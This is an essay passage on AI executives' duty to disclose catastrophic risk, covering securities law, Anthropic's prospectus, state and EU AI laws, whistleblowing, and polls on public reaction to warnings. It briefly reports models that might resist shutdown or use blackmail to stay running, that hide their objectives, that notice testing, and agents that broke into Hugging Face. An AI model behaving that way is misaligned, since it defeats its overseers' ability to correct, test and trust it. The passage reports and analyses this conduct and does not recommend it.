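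The argument that speaking plainly means losing access to officials is also much weaker for chief executives than for junior advocates. Altman and Amodei have addressed the Senate and the United Nations, and officials are unlikely to stop meeting them because they say "extinction". The two executives have more to fear from investors, or from a government that resents criticism, but neither fear is a public-spirited reason to be vague.

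In November 2026 Mowshowitz suggested first asking people whether they would ideally want a pause, and only then asking how to achieve one. A leader who would welcome a pause but talks only about the obstacles gives officials the impression that he wants to carry on.

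## Ethical and legal duties to disclose beliefs about risk

Advocates of frank talk about catastrophic risk mostly defend it by pointing to its effects on officials and the public. But AI company leaders may have a duty to tell people the truth regardless of those effects, because their companies expose people to a danger that the leaders understand better. US law enforces parts of that duty, mainly to protect investors.

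### The duty to warn

A landlord who knows that a boiler may explode should tell the tenants, even if they never ask, because he controls the boiler and they could move out if they knew. The head of an AI company is in much the same position. Nobody could escape a global catastrophe by moving, but people who are warned can still press for laws, refuse to invest or leave a job.

Courts sometimes impose a similar duty on people who did not create the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaching confidentiality. An AI leader has no single intended victim to warn, but he has more responsibility for the danger than the therapist had because his company helps to create it.

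A leader can fail in this duty without lying. Suppose he thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10%. He lies if he calls it negligible. If he says that his products have never caused a serious accident, that may be true, but it misleads listeners who conclude that he thinks the risk is small. If he says nothing, he does not change their existing beliefs.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that, contrary to what many people think, misleading is usually no better than lying, since the listener ends up with the same false belief either way. Silence about a risk is usually easier to excuse, because nobody can tell everyone everything, but that excuse is weak for someone who is helping to create the risk.

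### Uncertain beliefs

An executive might object that his 10% estimate is only a guess. He may think, for example, that AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk of disaster. That averages to 10%, but he would be more candid if he gave both possibilities and said what evidence would decide between them.

Uncertainty does not excuse silence when the possible harm is very large. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI's threat to human existence. They rely on the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument does not cover companies, but telling people about a danger is much less burdensome than regulating it, so the case for disclosure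 should need less evidence.

Someone can imagine a catastrophe arising from almost any technology, and if executives had to publish every faint fear, people would ignore all the warnings. A reasonable test for disclosure is whether the executive acts on the belief. An executive who uses it to decide which safeguards to buy or which models to hold back can't call it too speculative to share.

### Consent and stopping

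A surgeon tells a patient about the risks of an operation so that the patient can refuse it. People exposed to AI have no such choice, so warning them is not the same as getting their consent. Requiring every person's consent would not work, because one objector could then block any power station or vaccine factory. Democracies usually let legislatures accept or reject such risks for everyone, and legislators can't do this properly if the people who understand the risk don't disclose their estimates.

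People who disclose a danger they are creating usually still have a duty to reduce it. A driver who shouts that his brakes are failing must still try to stop the car. If AI leaders are right that others would create the same danger anyway, they may be entitled to continue, but they should then reduce the risk where they can and help governments stop everyone from creating it. If they are wrong, even a frank warning does not excuse them for continuing.

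### What securities law requires

US securities law has detailed disclosure rules that protect people who buy and sell shares. A company generally breaks them only if it misstates or omits something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

The Supreme Court explained how this applies to uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger missed the higher price. The company argued that merger talks aren't material until the parties have agreed on a price and structure. The Court instead told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its likely magnitude for the company, so even an improbable event can be material if its effect would be large enough.

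By this test, an AI accident could easily be material. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reported that investors might value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company would then be an expected loss of $15 billion, nearly as much as its revenue in the first half of 2026. Courts don't do this multiplication, but it shows why a small probability doesn't justify leaving out the risk.

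Before the filing, the news site The State of AI suggested that human extinction might be "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". It could be a category error because extinction would ruin every investment equally. Mowshowitz joked in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if the company killed everyone, its stock and its bonds would "perform identically". The probability of extinction therefore doesn't help an investor choose between them. The probability of a disaster whose survivors could sue the company is much more useful.

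Silence is generally lawful unless a rule requires disclosure. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company may therefore avoid liability under that rule by saying nothing about a danger, but not by disclosing only the reassuring facts.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court set out when a company can be liable for stating an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false factual claim, or if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to hear. The Court's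 example of such an omission was a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI company that called its models safe without testing them would have a similar problem.

When a company first sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing the main factors that make the investment risky. The prospectus is the main part of a registration document, and if that document is materially misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company also can't describe a problem as something that might happen if it already has.

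### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing for a share sale on 1 June 2026. In a short public notice, it disclosed little beyond the filing itself, because the law restricts promotion before a sale. Lawyers usually advise executives to stay quiet in the months before a sale, so Amodei took some legal risk by calling for an industry slowdown in September. That month, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor asked how lawyers would write up the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

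The public version, published on 26 October, has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 pages to risks in its own listing that year, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length of the risk section is weak evidence of candour, because companies often list every risk their lawyers can think of, since it is harder for investors to sue over a danger they were told about.

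ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

This sentence is much weaker than what Amodei says in public. In it, Anthropic reports other people's concerns without saying whether it shares them, and gives no probability. A reader who assumes that Anthropic's safeguards are appropriate could conclude that the danger comes from other companies. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it greatly played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

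Anthropic was franker about particular weaknesses. It admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them, according to ABC News. The company also said that its best models had shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company acknowledged models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation.

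Other admissions concern how little Anthropic may know about its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In an earlier draft, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic conceded that models may notice when they are being tested, which significantly limits what the tests can show. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that they are right. These admissions embarrass the company and do little to advertise it.

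| Subject | Public statements | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | People have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Loss of control | Amodei warns that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Pace | Amodei wants the industry to slow down | Models may develop faster than the company can put safety measures in place |
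| AI that improves itself | Amodei wants a legal brake on the fully automated form | Anthropic could lose to its rivals without it, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The statements in the last row may be consistent, since a law that slowed every company would not make Anthropic fall behind. But anyone who read only the prospectus would probably think Amodei was less worried than he is.

Leaving Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe out of the prospectus probably did not make it unlawful. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* and many other articles had reported the figure a year earlier, and a buyer who already knew the figure could hardly claim to have been deceived by its omission. Omitting an unpublished estimate would be harder to defend, especially if the company had also told investors that it believed catastrophe was very unlikely.

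OpenAI's filing would be a useful comparison, but it is not yet public. In *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Wehner (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted a draft. OpenAI plans to list in 2027. A company can keep such a draft private until shortly before it starts marketing the shares.

### People who do not own shares

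Securities law does very little to inform the wider public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus presents harms to humanity as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, it includes a cyberattack on a hospital because the attack might damage the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. It must report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports describe effort rather than results, and he proposes a second document on the risks to everyone else. The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce because only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over it.

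The law can discourage candour. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". After an accident, a victim's lawyer could use Amodei's essays to show that the company foresaw the danger. A rival that had never mentioned the danger would be harder to sue on that ground. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise a chief executive to put warnings in the prospectus, where they protect the company, and keep them out of speeches.

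### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

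The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
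- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is far below extinction, but the definition still leaves out much of what leaders mean when they give a p(doom). Amodei's 25% covers what the whole industry might do over an unspecified period, while the California ban concerns risk from the speaker's own models. The definition also excludes slow harms, such as people gradually losing political power to machines, because no single incident causes them.

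The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely denies a danger that his own tests have revealed may be acting in good faith, but not reasonably. One who privately puts the risk from his models at 10% but calls it zero is not acting in good faith. Nobody has a reliable method for making broad forecasts, so a court would probably accept a wide range of honest estimates.

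The ban could also apply to exaggeration, such as a material claim about a catastrophic danger that a company invented to make its model sound powerful. Critics allege this conduct when they call the warnings marketing, but proving it would require evidence of what the speaker believed.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

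California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require chief executives to publish their personal estimates of catastrophic risk, but officials may learn from the summaries about dangers that executives leave out of their speeches.

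### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's law, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York allows larger penalties than California, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York, but usually have 15 days in California.

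The European Union relies more on regulators than on public statements. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test the models and protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the Act does not directly confront extinction. That is a fair description of the main text, but signatories to the accompanying code of practice are asked to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

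A chief executive could make reassuring statements in an interview without breaching the EU duties, but the company must not give incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, which Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million.

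### What staff may disclose

When leaders say too little, employees may be the only people who can correct them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree in writing never to criticise the company, and had threatened to take back shares already earned by those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms. Anthropic acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

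On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated.

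The signatories asked companies to stop banning staff from criticizing them over risks, to create anonymous ways to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably object that one mistaken employee might publish instructions for a weapon or a way to steal a model. The signatories tried to meet this objection by asking staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

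SB 53 grants part of what they wanted. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, even if the company has broken no law. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, and only when they report to state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer in another department, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, would have to rely on other laws. New York's Act has no whistleblower section.

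Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, federal law also forbids it to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. That law would protect an employee who showed that executives were hiding a known danger from shareholders, but not one who thought the company was endangering humanity if the company had told shareholders about that danger.

### An executive who "takes safety seriously"

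Suppose an executive privately believes there is a 10% chance that his company's models will cause a catastrophe. When asked about the danger, he says only that the company "takes safety seriously". The company employs a safety team and tests its models, so the statement is literally true. Most of his listeners conclude that he thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

| Rule | Does it reach the statement? | What would change the answer |
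|---|---|---|
| Moral duty to warn | Yes, because he misleads people his company endangers | He gives his estimate and his reasons |
| Federal rule against securities fraud | Probably not, because the phrase is vague | He adds a false detail, or says he believes the models are safe |
| Prospectus rules | They require the company to describe the danger, but probably not his 10% | The company states an opinion that his estimate contradicts |
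| California's SB 53 | Probably not | He denies the risk, or claims safeguards the company lacks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, once in force | The same changes as in California |
| EU AI Act | No | The company misleads the European Commission |

Securities law gives investors little ground to sue an AI executive over vague statements about safety. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. More specific claims are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a federal judge let investors sue over the company's statements about safety, including accident rates that the investors said were false. An AI executive would take a similar risk if he gave investors a false figure for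 the share of computing power his company devotes to safety.

SB 53 comes closest to applying to an executive who answers a direct question about catastrophe with a stock phrase, because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones, including statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. California's attorney general could argue that the phrase implies the risk is under control. The company would answer that the executive had described its efforts and given no opinion of the danger. That defence would probably succeed unless internal documents showed that the safety team had no influence or that managers had ignored its findings.

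Testifying under oath might not make an executive disclose that he puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness about his own Swiss bank accounts. The witness replied that his company had once had one, which was true but hid the fact that he had once had one too. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, holding that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. A senator who wants the executive's own estimate would therefore have to ask for it specifically, and keep asking until he gives it or refuses.

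## Experiments and polls on how the public responds

Whether AI leaders' warnings help or harm safety depends heavily on how people react, though leaders may have a duty to disclose their fears regardless. Warnings could make people care more about AI, distract them from its present harms, wear them out or turn them against it. Researchers have tested some of these effects by showing people a warning and measuring what changed. Pollsters have also asked Americans about AI since before the 2023 extinction statement.

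### The distraction argument

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to this view, quotes that line.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument step by step. It starts from four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

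- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument then assumes that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms.

The philosophers doubt every step of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects were real, people who start to worry about extinction may also worry more about everything else AI does.

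This reply makes a stronger case that the distraction argument is unproven than that it is false. One governor's choices are weak evidence about other legislatures, and ChatGPT's success doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose which problem to work on. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, though readers can check the argument themselves.

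*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction among 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second split between the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only supportive results afterwards.

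The researchers randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

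| Effect of reading about existential threats | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

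An effect of 0.25 on a five-point scale would result if a quarter of the readers moved up by one point. The correction accounts for the testing of 69 hypotheses, because with that many tests some will look significant by chance.

The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less. The larger third study did not reproduce it, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

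This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. Readers can be very worried about both catastrophe and these harms, but newspapers and legislatures have to divide limited space and time between them. The critics are mainly worried about how they do this, which surveys of readers can't show.

### Company heads as messengers

Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the news but did not test whether the speaker mattered. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to receive the same warning of catastrophe from either a company head or an independent scientist. This gap matters because much of the dispute is about whether people should believe a warning from someone who profits from AI.

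The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the American research firm Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

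For the August groups, the firm replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. So the break-in may not explain all of the improvement. It would still make sense for people to trust an event more than an executive's forecast, since the event happened regardless of what the executive stood to gain.

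The same groups supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. If most voters are like them, leaders don't have to frighten the public to win its support for these measures.

An experiment on messages about AI and the environment, rather than catastrophic risk, found that the messenger hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered ratings of that effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The source had a detectable effect on only one of many outcomes,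 how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

That result transfers poorly to Altman or Amodei, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither source was selling AI. The more useful finding here is that people who read the negative text became less willing to use AI in future and somewhat more willing to regulate AI companies. This counts against the idea that any alarming message about AI attracts customers, though a message about AI's dangerous power might make the technology seem impressive in a way that one about electricity use doesn't.

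Other studies have used real warnings from well-known people, but the text differed from person to person. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Any difference between the groups could come from the author's reputation or from the argument. Only 111 of the 1,090 experts Field approached took part, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to do so.

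*Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people that Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, ran with the American and Dutch public in 2023. Each person saw one article or video. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The items listed include a video of Musk's warnings and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's. One reader thought the clip worked especially well because Hawking was a respected scientist who didn't divide people politically, while another credited a persuasive guest. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from asking people about extinction twice.

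In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a statement from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. This is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that ordinary listeners give more weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, as courts do.

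### Admitting doubts

Amodei advises people who warn about AI to acknowledge uncertainty. Research on other subjects shows that this can make a message more or less persuasive, depending on how the speaker does it.

The 1940s research that The Straits Times mentioned began with American soldiers. In early 1945, Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested broadcasts arguing that the war with Japan would be long. They reported in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) that adding arguments for a short war made the broadcast more effective with soldiers who had disagreed at first and with the better educated, but less effective with those who already agreed.

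Daniel O'Keefe later combined many such studies in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999). He found that raising an objection and answering it made a message more persuasive than leaving the objection out, but raising it without answering it made the message less persuasive.

An informal survey about AI by the research group AI Impacts fits that pattern. The group asked people for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed them an argument for the danger, and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

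The survey's results were noisy. A dummy argument, that AI might contribute to music production, moved people's answers about as much as some of the real arguments did. The argument that experts are worried did worst. One reader suggested this was because the text gave experts' estimate as about 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. If so, a leader who says 2% may reassure much of the audience and one who says 25% may alarm it, even if both want to convey that the danger is serious.

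A leader who follows these findings would state his doubts and explain why he is worried anyway. This is also more candid, since listeners learn why he rejects the reassuring view.

### Fear and false alarms

Many campaigners believe that talk of extinction frightens people into ignoring the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that most people underestimate exponential growth, and that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover.

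The last explanation is the most convincing. The Engagious groups likewise responded to something that had happened. The claim about death is weaker, because *Many Labs 4*, a large attempt to replicate a classic experiment on reminders of mortality, failed to find the effect. Research on fear in general also suggests the opposite. Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) combined 127 papers, mostly on health, and found that frightening messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. A smoker can stop smoking, but someone who hears that AI may kill everyone can do very little alone. Leaders can at least partly solve that problem by naming a law that people can ask their representatives to pass.

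Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise the public. Their test is more relevant to advertising campaigns than to a chief executive's Senate testimony, because a message that is poor at producing petitions can still persuade an official or an engineer.

Repeated warnings may also lead people to ignore later ones if the earlier ones prove false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

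Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI, because residents know within an hour whether a tornado has come. Amodei's 25% has no deadline, so nobody will be able to call it a false alarm. Dated warnings, such as the one he gave in September 2026 about a swarm of agents, are riskier for the speaker. If no swarm has taken over large parts of the internet by September 2027, many people will remember the deadline and forget that he said "might". But leaving out dates to protect the speaker's reputation would make the warnings less useful and harder to test.

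### A Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who favours blunt talk of extinction, spoke at Harvard about his book. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 15 minutes to ask questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

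Among the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

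These figures can't be applied to the public because the audience selected itself. People who find the idea of AI killing everyone ridiculous are unlikely to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's initial estimates were also unusually high. When another team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%, although Kestin and Soares asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised its estimates.

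There was also selection among the people who attended. Of about 180 attendees, roughly half are missing from the matched results, and those who were bored or annoyed may have been less likely to complete both surveys. The 29 people who raised their estimates are 33% of the matched group, but only 16% of the audience if nobody else raised theirs.

The survey also had no control group, so it can't distinguish the effect of the arguments from politeness towards a speaker who had just spent an hour making them. Soares and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. The survey still provides some evidence that a long, frank discussion can shift the views of interested newcomers, who are probably the people most worth inviting to one.

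### The polls from 2023 to 2026

Small differences in a poll's question can affect its results more than a year of news. In 2023, two pollsters asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, quoted word for word. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. A YouGov poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, which Kestin and Soares cite, found that 70% agreed. Those who disagreed in the Rethink Priorities survey most often said that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more.

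Polls that repeat the same question give the best evidence on a trend. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It reported the 2025 result in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Gallup and Bentley University have asked how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and Gallup asked about safety rules in another survey, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025).

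Several new polls with different questions are available for autumn 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the Associated Press. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives the survey's main figure. The other polls are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

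| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 38% more concerned than excited |
| August 2023 | Pew | Same question | 52% |
| August 2024 | Pew | Same question | 51% |
| June 2025 | Pew | Same question | 50% |
| 2023 | Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% "some" or "a lot" |
| 2025 | Gallup | Same question | 31% |
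| Spring 2025 | Gallup | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
| October 2026 | ABC, Post and Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad |

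Public concern about AI jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stayed level for two years. It probably rose again in 2026, judging by the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. The other 2026 figures can't be compared with Pew's, because they show how many people think AI is "bad for society", while Pew asked whether people are "more concerned than excited".

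In polls taken within weeks of each other, Quinnipiac found 73% of respondents concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI, while the ABC poll found 33% who thought there was a high risk of extinction. Both results can be right, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be concerned and still not call the risk high.

Support for regulation was already very high before the warnings of 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, though this is only a correlation. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Gallup's trust question is about businesses in general, so it is a poor measure of trust in OpenAI or Anthropic, but the results give no sign that the early warnings destroyed confidence in companies that use AI.

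### Whether the warnings wore people out

In *Up and Down with Ecology: The "Issue-Attention Cycle"* (1972), the political scientist Anthony Downs argued that the public rarely stays interested in a problem for long. People discover it with alarm and are eager to solve it. Then they realise how much a solution would demand of them, grow bored or discouraged, and turn to something else. Later events may briefly revive their interest.

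If warnings about AI followed this cycle, concern should have fallen after 2023, but it did not on Pew's question. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good did fall, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed a range of polls up to 2025 and found that worry about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%.

However, attention is different from concern, because people may tell a pollster they are worried about something they otherwise never think about. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the British government's AI safety summit that November. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The public had paid so little attention to the subject that it is unlikely to have grown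 tired of it.

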